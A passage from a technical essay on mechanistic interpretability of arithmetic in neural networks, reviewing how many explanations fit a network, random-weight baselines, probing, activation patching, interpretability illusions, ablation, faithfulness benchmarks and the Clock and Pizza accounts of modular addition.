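If the helix can account even for neurons that respond to a range of results, it may be correct or merely flexible enough to fit any finding. Sceptics suspect that many published interpretations, including the tables and rules, are similarly flexible. Much of their evidence comes from networks that don't do arithmetic, so their arguments may not fully apply here.

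### 45,543 explanations of one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough to search exhaustively.

Their first search started from the network's parts. They ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. Within each of these, they tried to interpret every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. An interpretation passed if translating one layer's activations into 0s and 1s and then applying the next gate gave the same result as running the network and translating afterwards. On average, 536 interpretations passed per subnetwork, for a total of 45,543.

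The second search started from algorithms. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that build XOR from simpler gates and would fit into a network of this depth. They tested two, looking for groups of neurons that could act as each intermediate gate, and accepted only a perfect interchange intervention accuracy. Both formulas passed, with a total of 159 different assignments of neurons to gates.

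Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that performed the task.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement, though. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even when they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. They also convert each activation to one of two values, and there can be several places to set the threshold. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Addition describes the neuron better than either gate. Numerical interpretations use the activations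 as they are, so they avoid this particular ambiguity.

XOR also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A model that adds modulo 59 has to handle 3,481 inputs with the same neurons, which should rule out many more explanations. But nobody can search such a model exhaustively, and Méloux and colleagues reasonably reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

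Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always identify the full mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, gives a small example. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The network still works if we zero either neuron alone, so there are two equally simple explanations, one based on A and one on B, and each omits half of the mechanism. If we set A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation based on B alone fails to predict. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation based on A alone in the same way.

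Some of the ambiguity therefore comes from weak tests, and better interventions can remove it. They may not remove all of it, because the 159 placements in the XOR network already passed this stronger type of test.

### Maps that can find any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for an algorithm's variables in linear subspaces of a network's activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any invertible map instead. They proved that some map will then match the network perfectly to any algorithm for the task, under five assumptions:

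- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that would produce it.
- The network is large enough to host the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The arithmetic prompts from earlier show why this is plausible. Suppose the algorithm needs the cosine of the sum at period 10. Each prompt has a different activation vector, so an unrestricted map can assign the right value to each one individually, such as −0.81 for "6+8=". If a researcher swaps in the cosine from a different prompt, the map can translate the altered values back into some activation vector that gives the answer the algorithm predicts. The network only has to give each prompt a different activation vector, because the map does the trigonometry. An equally good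 map would exist for written addition with carrying, or for looking up answers in a table.

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues covers only networks that solve the task, although they summarise it as showing that any network can be mapped to any algorithm. Their evidence about untrained networks comes from experiments. They gave Pythia language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, the order in which the two names appear. When they used a reversible neural network to map the models to this algorithm, interchange intervention accuracy was close to perfect even for models with random weights.

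Two further results limit the force of this objection. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and during training their scores roughly followed the model's own ability. When the test sentences used names that were missing from the training sentences, the flexible map failed too.

The theorem doesn't directly undermine the main numerical interpretations. Feucht and colleagues searched for linear subspaces in Llama, and Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix with a single matrix. Yip and colleagues worked from the weights and needed no learned map of this kind. A sceptic can still ask why linear maps should be the right ones. Sutter and colleagues lean towards them but admit they can't formally justify the preference.

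For feedforward layers, there is a fairly good reason to restrict the map to a linear one, regardless of the result a researcher hopes for. A neuron starts by taking a dot product with the residual stream, so it can immediately use any quantity that a linear map can extract, but not one that takes a ten-layer network to extract. This doesn't prove that the neuron uses the quantities it could read.

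Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that can be found in it with some map, since a researcher with the map could control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that not every such algorithm explains what the network does. We usually want an explanation to help us predict what a model will do on new inputs or after further training, and a map tailored to known inputs doesn't help with that. They cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues, who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would handle altered versions of a task, such as a price comparison in Turkish lira.

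They also say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks. In the experiment they refer to, a task about whether pairs of objects match, that is true of only one of the three algorithms. For the other two, the reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps, so we can't count on misleading maps being hard to learn. Testing whether the maps generalise is a better safeguard, and the failure on unfamiliar names supports this. For addition, that would mean fitting the subspaces on some numbers and testing the swaps on others.

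### How many numbers a fit may use

Ordinary curve fitting can be too flexible in the same way. Take any list of 100 values, one for each integer from 0 to 99. It could be a neuron's activations or the output of a random number generator. Waves with periods of 100, 50, 33.3, 25 and so on down to 2 will reproduce the list exactly. There are 49 such periods longer than 2, and each contributes a cosine and a sine. Period 2 contributes only a cosine, because its sine is zero at every integer, and a constant completes the set:

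49 × 2 + 1 + 1 = 100

With 100 adjustable numbers for 100 values, the claim that "the neuron computes a sum of waves" can't be false. It becomes informative only if the sum has far fewer terms than there are values, and if it fits much better than it would fit a pattern with no structure. A short calculation (not from any of the papers) gives the benchmark for values drawn at random from a normal distribution:

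| Waves fitted to 100 random values, plus a constant | Average share of variance explained |
| --- | --- |
| One circle, chosen in advance | 2% |
| Four circles, chosen in advance | 8% |
| The best one of 49 circles | 9% |
| The best four of 49 circles | 27% |
| All 49 circles and period 2 | 100% |

Choosing the periods after looking at the data more than triples how much four circles explain, but the resulting formula looks just as short. A parameter count therefore has to include the search for those periods.

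Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix does reasonably well by this standard. One of its nine quantities, the sine of period 2, is zero at every integer, and the remaining eight are few enough for the control with shuffled numbers to be informative. However, random values are easy to beat because almost any smooth curve has more structure than noise, so the comparison with a polynomial is a harder test.

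A linear probe on Llama's residual stream has 4,096 adjustable weights, more than enough to fit any pattern over 100 numbers, so a good fit may come from the probe rather than the model. But if the probe's flexibility explained why Feucht and colleagues recovered a circle of period 10, they should have recovered one of period 7 just as well, which makes the periods they could not recover a useful control.

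The evidence for a numerical reading is strongest in the small models of modular addition. Any pattern over 59 numbers can be split into 29 circles and a constant. If the pattern is random, the best single circle explains about 14% of its variance on average, and neurons in an untrained network with random embeddings should score about the same. In the main model of Yip and colleagues, one circle explains more than 96% for most neurons. Their description also reduces 118 numbers per neuron to five, which takes the whole layer from 60,416 numbers to 2,560, and the relation between the phases removes another 512.

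With enough rules to choose from, some neurons may match one by chance. The share of Llama's important neurons that Nikankin and colleagues matched to a rule would therefore be more informative alongside the match rate for neurons that have learned nothing about arithmetic.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the lesson to neural networks. A method that finds a mechanism in a network with random weights can produce that finding even when the network has learned nothing.

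This suggests a simple test. Score an interpretation on the trained network, repeat the whole analysis on B randomised copies, and compute

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies the smallest possible value is 1/21, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such tests with linear probes, each against 100 randomised copies. In the first, probes on every layer of BERT predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised copies. In the second, on parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the copies. The third used Pythia-160M and the geographical coordinates of places. Probes on the raw trained embeddings had an R² of about 0.45. Passing these embeddings through random blocks lowered it to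 about 0.38. The trained blocks did better than the random ones, clearly so by the final layers. Much of what a probe finds in a late layer may therefore already have been in the embeddings.

Language models' embeddings already represent individual numbers as points on circles. When a model adds *a* and *b*, finding the last digit of *a* in layer 10 is therefore little evidence of what the earlier layers compute. Even a probe for the sum could succeed when the model has learned no mechanism for addition. A random feedforward layer that receives both numbers computes thousands of arbitrary nonlinear functions of them, and some weighted sum of those functions may approximate the cosine of *a* + *b*. The appropriate comparison is a model with the trained embeddings and everything after them randomised.

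The objection is much weaker against experiments that change the model's answers. A model with random blocks can't add, so it has no accuracy for an ablation to reduce and can't reproduce the damage from zeroing Llama's 28 neurons. Activation swaps provide weaker evidence if the map from activations to variables is flexible, as the random Pythia models showed.

A similar problem applies to lookup tables. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 finding by Heap and colleagues that sparse autoencoders extract apparently interpretable features from random transformers. A sparse autoencoder resembles the transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used on Claude, but it reproduces a set of activations instead of a layer's output. A feature with a neat description is therefore weak evidence without an intervention on the trained model, such as swapping Claude's last-digit features.

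Comparison with a randomised baseline is a weak test, as the paper concedes. Passing it shows that training produced some structure, but a trigonometric description and a set of rules could both pass it for the same neurons.

### No fact, or not enough evidence

These arguments can support the strong conclusion that there is no fact about which function a layer computes. They can also support the more modest conclusion that there may be such a fact, but current evidence doesn't establish it.

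The strong conclusion has to concern the choice among shorter descriptions of the layer, since the weights already determine its exact function for every possible input. Méloux and colleagues compare this choice to one in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If two descriptions of a layer agree on every input and every intervention, asking which one is correct may well be pointless. But many rival descriptions disagree on some input or intervention. For example, a table of last digits and the addition of angles give different results on pairs of digits missing from the training data, so we can use the network's behaviour to decide between them.

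Some experimental evidence also suggests that networks with the same behaviour can differ in ways that correspond to different algorithms. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count its entries. They turned each program into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it, all at least 96% accurate. They compared the models' internal representations, allowing only linear maps between them. Their score is high when the representations can't be used to tell whether two models came from different programs. It was high for models built from the same program, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and was only 0.01 between sorting and counting models.

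This counts against the strong conclusion, at least if we accept linear maps as the standard of comparison. But it doesn't provide a way to find the algorithm in a trained network, because the variants were copies designed to preserve a known program, and nobody knows Llama's program in advance. Sun and Toneva regard alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient for saying that a model implements it.

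The modest conclusion is harder to dispute, but the evidence for it is stronger in some models than in others. Yip and colleagues can say that a layer's output stays within a few percent of a particular integral without ruling out other descriptions, since two descriptions of the same layer can both be accurate. Researchers haven't measured a comparable error for Llama's 28 neurons, so a sceptic can accept every published result about those neurons and still doubt that they compute the cosine of a sum.

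## What probing, patching and ablation can show about a numerical claim

Measuring the missing error for Llama's 28 neurons would be one part of a longer test. A researcher who thinks that a layer computes a particular function can go through six steps:

1. Write down the formula and the intermediate values it predicts.
2. Fit the formula on some inputs and check it on others.
3. Probe for the predicted values before and after the layer.
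4. Put the formula's values in place of the real activations.
5. Ablate the proposed neurons, then ablate everything in the layer except them.
6. Replace the whole layer with the formula.

Each step can mislead, some of them by making a wrong formula look right and some by hiding a correct one.

### Choosing predictions that can fail

Suppose the claim is that layer 18 adds numbers on a circle of period 10. For 17 + 25, the angles are 252° and 180°. The product of their cosines is 0.31 and the product of their sines is 0, so the cosine of the sum should be 0.31. If the model used written addition instead, some variable should equal 1 for the carry from 7 + 5. If it used a table of last digits, some unit should respond to 7 and 5 together.

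All three procedures give 42, so finding 42 in the activations favours none of them. Finding the cosine of the sum isn't much better, because anything that encodes the last digit also determines that cosine. The best targets are values that only one procedure needs, such as the separate products of cosines and sines.

The choice of held-out inputs also affects what a probe's success shows. Two numbers from 0 to 99 make 10,000 pairs but only 199 totals. If a researcher holds out 2,000 pairs at random, almost every total still appears among the other 8,000. A flexible probe could then pass by learning a separate value for each total, with no rule connecting them. Holding out every pair with certain totals, such as 42 and 57, prevents this. A formula that passes this stricter test and beats the randomised controls described earlier has captured a real regularity. If it fails, either the formula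 is wrong or the fit had too few totals to learn from.

### Probes before and after the layer

If layer 18 computes the cosine of the sum, a linear probe should recover it more accurately after the layer than before. If the probe is equally accurate before the layer, an earlier layer has already computed the cosine. An improvement shows that the layer made the value easier to read, but a layer with random weights can sometimes do that too. In a useful check called a control task, researchers assign each total an arbitrary number and fit the same kind of probe to those numbers. If the probe does almost as well on the arbitrary numbers, its accuracy on the cosine is weak evidence about the model.

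A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use for the task, a warning Feucht and colleagues cite from a 2022 review by Belinkov. Their results on Llama include an example. On questions about months, their probes recovered the circle of twelve at the word for the starting month in layers throughout the model. But at the last position, where the model adds, they couldn't reliably recover such a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although their swaps had located the result right after layer 18. The addition therefore doesn't seem to depend on the circle of months.

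A failed probe is also ambiguous. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained small transformers to continue lists of pairs that satisfy y = wx, where the slope w differs from list to list. Suppose the first pair is (2, 6) and the next x is 5. A model can divide 6 by 2 to get w = 3 and then multiply by 5. It can also divide 5 by 2 and multiply the result, 2.5, by 6. Both methods give 15, but the second never computes w, so a probe for w could fail even though the model does the arithmetic correctly.

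The larger models did encode the slope w, usually linearly, but it was harder to control their output by changing that encoding. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried to set the slope to 0.5 by changing the activations, they fully succeeded in 4 of 25 models and failed in 16. The other five were partial successes, including models that had encoded w² and produced slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5.

### Three ways to predict an oscillator

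The same researchers then set rival numerical methods against each other. Their task was to predict a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, from a list of its earlier positions and velocities. Without friction, the weight's acceleration is −ω² times its position, where ω sets how fast it oscillates. If we write the position and velocity as a vector, its rate of change is A times the vector, where A is a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0). With a time step of Δt, a model could find the next state in at least three ways:

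| Method | How it finds the next state | Value it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear multistep | Adds up several earlier states and their rates of change, with fixed weights | AΔt |
| Taylor expansion | Applies the terms (AΔt)^j / j! to the current state, up to some j | (AΔt)^j |
| Matrix exponential | Applies e^(AΔt) to the current state | e^(AΔt) |

The matrix exponential is exact, and the other two methods are approximations that work for small steps. For ω = 1, the matrix exponential rotates the state by the angle Δt, so it uses the same trigonometry as addition on a circle. If the weight starts at position 1 with no velocity, its position after 3 units of time is cos 3 = −0.99, but a Taylor expansion up to the third power gives 1 − 9/2 = −3.5. The time steps in the experiment ranged up to a full oscillation, so a model that used such an approximation would often be badly wrong.

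Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers, with one to five layers, and applied four criteria to each method. A probe should be able to read the method's value from the activations. Models that encode the value better should predict better. The value should also explain most of the variation in some set of activations. Finally, the model should still work when researchers replace its activations with ones predicted from the value alone. Without friction, the scores were:

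| Criterion | Multistep | Taylor | Exponential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of the best probe (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Models that still beat guessing after the replacement | 44% | 44% | 72% |

The exponential scores best on every criterion, but the other two methods do fairly well even though the models may not use them. All three values depend on the same two numbers, ω and Δt, so activations that encode one will partly encode the others. To check this, Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the exponential alone. The other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real ones, both for probing and for variance explained. A probe can therefore reach an R² of around 0.66 for a value that played no part in producing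 the activations. This is a good reason to be wary of a numerical interpretation that researchers haven't compared with alternatives.

Kantamneni and colleagues call the third criterion weak causal evidence, but even that seems too strong, because the researcher hasn't yet changed anything in the model. The replacement test gives stronger evidence. Errors after the replacement were about ten times smaller with the exponential than with the other methods. The researchers also changed Δt in the formula, inserted the resulting activations and checked whether the model predicted as though the time step had changed. This too worked best with the exponential. They conclude that the models probably use it, though perhaps alongside other methods.

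I accept this as a ranking of the three candidates, with some reservations. Even in the replacement test, the approximate methods beat guessing in 44% of models, and the artificial activations don't address that result. Beating guessing is an undemanding test, and the multistep value may pass it because e^(AΔt) is close to a constant plus AΔt for small steps. The two models that illustrate the change in Δt received the new activations at an attention layer, so the result applies to the whole transformer and doesn't show what its feedforward layers compute.

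The ranking was much less informative once friction was added. The share of variance explained by the exponential fell from 0.78 to 0.16, and all three methods together explained less than a quarter of it. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the models may use a method the researchers hadn't considered, and comparing candidate formulas can't identify the right one if it isn't among them.

### A patch that creates its own effect

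In the oscillator study, a formula determined what to insert. DAS instead learns which part of the activations to copy, and this flexibility can create an effect that the unmodified model doesn't have. An invented example with two neurons shows how.

Suppose the first neuron's activation is 1 when the sum is odd and −1 when it is even, and the second neuron's activation is 0 on every prompt. The first neuron's output weights are all zero. The second neuron would raise the scores of even answers if its activation were negative. The layer therefore does not influence whether the model gives an odd or even answer, although the first neuron's activation always shows whether the sum is odd or even.

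The prompt "2+3=" gives the activations (1, 0), and "6+8=" gives (−1, 0). Their components along the diagonal direction v = (0.71, 0.71) are 0.71 and −0.71. Patching the second prompt's component into the first adds the difference, −1.41, times v, which is (−1, −1), so the patched activations are (0, −1).

| What the researcher copies from "6+8=" | Patched activations | Effect on the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
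| First neuron | (−1, 0) | None |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | None |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | None |
| Diagonal direction | (0, −1) | Favours even answers |

The patch along the diagonal makes the model behave as if the parity of the sum had changed. It takes information from a neuron that has no effect and uses it to activate a neuron that normally carries no information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) calls the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant, and describes the result as an interpretability illusion. Feedforward layers have many disconnected directions that could produce this illusion. In GPT-2 Small, each layer's 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on the layer's output.

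Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in the kind of sentence Sutter and colleagues used, in which one of two named people gives something to the other. GPT-2 Small should end the sentence with the recipient's name. Earlier work had traced information about the order of the names to attention heads and found no significant contribution from the feedforward layer in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues still used DAS to find a direction for this information among that feedforward layer's neurons, and another in the residual stream just after it. They then measured how much each patch reduced the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. A reduction of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average after the patch.

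| What they copied | Feedforward neurons | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, minus the part that later steps ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the feedforward layer, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that the output weights ignore, and copying the whole layer has the opposite effect. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. Overfitting to particular sentences doesn't explain these results, because the test sentences used different names, places and wording from the training sentences.

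### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They pointed out that the feedforward patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream, and read the low rate as a failure to find anything. They also objected to measuring logit gaps, because the gap can halve without changing the answer, as when the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%.

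This warning about the measure is fair, but the original gap in GPT-2 was not that small. It averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and cutting it by 46.7% leaves odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. That is a large effect for a direction inside a layer, given that copying the whole layer has almost no effect.

Wu and colleagues' main argument is that the test also rejects good directions. They use a tiny network from the original paper, which turns an input x into three activations (x, 0, x) and outputs 2 times the second plus the third, which is x. Both sides treat the third activation as genuinely carrying x. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of its direction that the output ignores and then patch from x = 5 into x = 1, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would count this genuine direction as an illusion.

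However, they don't rescale the remaining direction to length 1, as the definition of the patch requires. They say in a footnote that rescaling would make the result worse, but a direct calculation with rescaling gives an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. The illusory direction also passes, because this network outputs a single number and only one direction in its activations can change that number. The example is therefore too small for the test to tell the two directions apart. GPT-2's layer writes 768 numbers, so the test doesn't have this particular problem there.

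Wu and colleagues also deny that these results are illusions, and regard them as facts about how activations vary. For a numerical claim, whether the results are called illusions matters less than whether the layer normally passes the value on. Copying the whole layer is a simple check of this, although it would miss two directions whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues think such cancellation is implausible, because they expect to find directions that produce these results in almost any feedforward layer between two components that exchange information.

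The illusion is less of a concern for Llama's arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues swapped subspaces of the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the illusion is less likely, and most of their swaps for calendar questions worked. They also chose the 28 neurons by what those neurons write to the residual stream, so they couldn't have picked neurons for directions that the output weights ignore.

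Another of Wu and colleagues' objections does apply here. Makelov and colleagues had also trained directions to change GPT-2 XL's answer about a landmark, using a single pair of facts for each direction. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction may fit only that pair, and may match only a trivial procedure that returns the other prompt's answer. A subspace for "sum" in plain addition has a similar problem. Even if it works on new prompts, it doesn't show which method of addition the model uses, since any method produces the sum.

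### Removing neurons, and everything else

Removing the 28 neurons damaged Llama's addition far more than removing the rest of layer 18 did. This supports the claim that these neurons matter, but removing them could have the same effect if they stored a table of last digits.

Ablation can also exaggerate a neuron's importance by giving it an unnatural value. One of Llama's two parity neurons always has a negative activation, so setting it to zero gives it a value it never has. Suppose the activation is −3 when both numbers are even and −1 otherwise. Later layers may depend on the constant part of this signal, and zero ablation removes that as well as the information about parity. Replacing the activation with its average over all pairs, −1.5, would also give the neuron a value that never occurs.

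Copying the neuron's activation from another prompt avoids this, because the neuron really takes that value. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such counterfactual ablations for this reason. But copied and original values can still form a combination that no prompt produces, such as (0, −1) in the example with two neurons.

A neuron can matter even if removing it does little harm. Makelov and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and colleagues, who found that later components can act as backups that become active only after an ablation. The earlier study of names in GPT-2 Small had also found backup attention heads. Something similar may have happened in Zhou and colleagues' filtering experiments on addition, where the feedforward layers made up for much of what the attention layers lost until the researchers filtered both. An ablation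 that leaves addition intact is therefore evidence against a proposed mechanism only if the researcher has also looked for components that might replace it.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

Mueller and colleagues compute faithfulness with the same formula as Nikankin and colleagues, but they apply it to the difference between two logits instead of a ratio of logits. One logit is for the right answer, and the other is for the answer to the prompt that supplies the replacement activations. The same circuit can therefore have two different faithfulness scores.

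Mueller and colleagues also separate two aims that share the name. Suppose a circuit omits some components that push the model away from the right answer, and so scores 1.2. This is better than 1 if the aim is to find what helps the model add, but it is an error of 0.2 if the aim is to describe what the model does. They measure both at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, so that the result doesn't depend on the choice of a single size.

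For addition and subtraction in Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was as follows, with 0 as the best possible score:

| How they chose the connections | Error |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching with mean ablation | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching with counterfactual ablation | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with counterfactual ablation, whole components only | 0.28 |

Attribution patching quickly approximates patching each connection one at a time. When it was used to find circuits for the task with names in GPT-2, switching from counterfactual to mean ablation raised the error from 0.03 to 0.29. Mueller and colleagues scored every circuit with counterfactual ablation, which, as they acknowledge, favored circuits also found that way. The difference shows how much the type of ablation matters, but it doesn't prove that the circuits found with mean ablation are wrong.

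Mueller and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Miller and colleagues, say that the choice of the second prompt largely defines the task. For example, if the second prompt for 17 + 25 is always something like 17 + 26, the tens digit of the answer rarely changes, so a circuit could score well without containing the components that produce that digit.

Even exact measurements can mislead when researchers make them one at a time. Mueller and colleagues patched every connection individually in two small language models, GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5. On the task with names, the resulting circuits had an error of 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5, where the fast approximation had an error of 0.15. They suspect that they used too few examples, and that the effects of removing connections separately don't predict the effect of removing many at once.

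### Looking for a carried 1

An error of 0.01 means the benchmark's methods can locate the parts of Llama that matter for arithmetic. Finding out what those parts compute was much harder. In another set of tests, Mueller and colleagues searched for the carry used in written addition, which is 1 in 17 + 25. If DAS finds a subspace for the carry, replacing its value with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0, should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

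In Llama's best layer, the answer changed as predicted in 65% of cases. In Gemma 2, a smaller model that reads each digit as a separate token, the figure was 35%, and no other method got above 44%. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance and the Llama results as "only faint signs of success".

The test's design suggests that even 65% is less impressive than it sounds. Half of the test pairs were random, and the other half resembled the pair 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Replacing the carry in 17 + 75 with the carry from 11 + 71 should change the answer from 92 to 82. But 82 is also the answer to 11 + 71, so copying that answer would produce the predicted change without any variable for the carry. If all the pairs in that half work this way, copying whole answers would score about 50% overall. Copying all the activations at one position scored 45% in the best layer, which fits this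 estimate.

Mueller and colleagues give two possible explanations for the weak results. The models may have no carry variable, or they may encode one in a form that linear methods can't find. Later work makes the first explanation somewhat more plausible. Feucht and colleagues used DAS on the same Llama model and successfully swapped the sum in almost 97% of cases, so the method can find arithmetic variables there. A model that adds on several circles at once also doesn't need to carry. The apparent lack of a carry variable is some evidence against written addition, but it doesn't rule out a table of last digits combined with a rough estimate, which doesn't need a carry either.

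The benchmark also gives reason for caution about interpretations that rely on sparse features, because sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary activations at isolating the variables that Mueller and colleagues tested. For the carry in Llama, the best scores were 55% and 58%. The lookup features in Claude were found with transcoders, which are a different tool, so this result doesn't refute them. It does show that a unit people can interpret doesn't necessarily match a variable in the computation.

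### Replacing the layer

The most demanding test replaces the layer's output with the formula's as the model runs. If the model's answers stay the same on held-out inputs, the formula captures everything about the layer that those answers depend on. The researcher should also try substituting the layer's average output, because a model that barely depends on the layer would pass the test with almost any formula.

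Passing a replacement test doesn't show how the neurons compute the result. For example, this remained unknown when Nanda and colleagues replaced neurons with polynomials. A formula can also score highly despite containing errors, as in Palumbo and colleagues' test on logical formulas.

For layer 18 of Llama, such a test could be simple. The proposed circles have periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A sine and a cosine give the sum's position on each circle, but the sine for period 2 is always zero, so eleven numbers are enough for all six. A researcher could use some of the totals to fit a matrix that predicts the layer's output from these eleven numbers and a constant, then run Llama on the other totals with the predictions in place of the layer's real outputs. If accuracy stayed near 95%, the layer's contribution to addition would depend on little more than the sum's position on the circles.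 The rest of the model would then have to supply the hundreds digit, since 14 and 114 have the same position on all six. If accuracy fell well below the 86% that Llama keeps with only the 28 neurons, those neurons must be passing on information that the circles leave out.

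## Whether the competing readings describe different computations

If eleven sines and cosines could replace layer 18, so could a table with 100 rows. All eleven numbers depend only on the remainder when the sum is divided by 100, so a researcher could list the predicted output for each remainder, and Llama would behave exactly the same with the table as with the formula. A dispute over which one the layer uses might then be about notation. Researchers have already had two such disputes about small networks, one over modular addition and one over reordering objects.

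### Clock, Pizza and the Chinese Remainder Theorem

Zhong and colleagues presented Clock and Pizza as different algorithms, which counted against universality, the hypothesis that networks find similar solutions when they learn the same task. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues defend the hypothesis in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that all these networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

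The original theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a *coset*, the set of numbers with that remainder. Here the cosets are {3, 10, 17, …} and {10, 23, 36, …}, and only 10 is in both. This method doesn't work for addition modulo 59, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by.

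An *approximate coset* contains numbers that lie close together on a circle instead of numbers with equal remainders. At frequency 12, numbers that are 5 apart are almost neighbours, because 12 × 5 = 60 is one more than 59, which leaves them only 6° apart. The numbers 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 therefore form a short arc around 11. In general, the arc around c is

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

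where d is the step that moves a number one place along the circle. At frequency 18 the step is 23, and the arc around 11 is 24, 47, 11, 34 and 57. The two arcs have only 11 in common, so the two circles together identify it.

A wrong answer is a serious rival only if it lies near the right one on every circle. Each extra circle makes this less likely by a roughly constant factor, so the number of circles needed grows with the logarithm of p. This is the claim that O(log n) features suffice, where n is the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies put the correct answer ahead of every wrong one by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

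m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough at p = 59 and eleven at p = 59,000. The number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically in trained networks. However, the proof assumes that every circle contributes a full Clock score whatever the difference between a and b, so it doesn't cover the differences at which a Pizza circle contributes little.

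McCracken and colleagues count two networks as using the same algorithm if both have a few frequencies, wave-shaped neurons, and phases that pick out different approximate cosets containing the answer. They compare this template to a search algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can differ in their implementation. Their claim is therefore compatible with most of what Zhong and colleagues found.

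The template is also loose, because its definition lets an approximate coset be as long as the whole circle. Finding that every neuron fires on an approximate coset therefore tells us little, though it does rule out neurons that fire on scattered numbers, as neurons implementing an arbitrary table would.

The main evidence is that, in networks made only of feedforward layers, McCracken and colleagues could replace every neuron's input with waves in a plus waves in b and keep 100% accuracy. In transformers this worked only in the first layer, and deeper layers also needed waves in a + b. They also trained networks on addition modulo 66, which isn't prime. These networks tended to learn frequencies that produce exact cosets, but often learned just one of them alongside others that don't, so even here they didn't simply implement the original theorem.

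### A disc where a circle should be

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that Clock and Pizza aren't different circuits. Their argument is based on the feedforward layer's input. If attention had already multiplied the coordinates, as Zhong and colleagues' version of Clock requires, all pairs with the same sum would reach the layer at the same point on a circle, whereas the pairs would fill a disc if attention had only averaged the coordinates.

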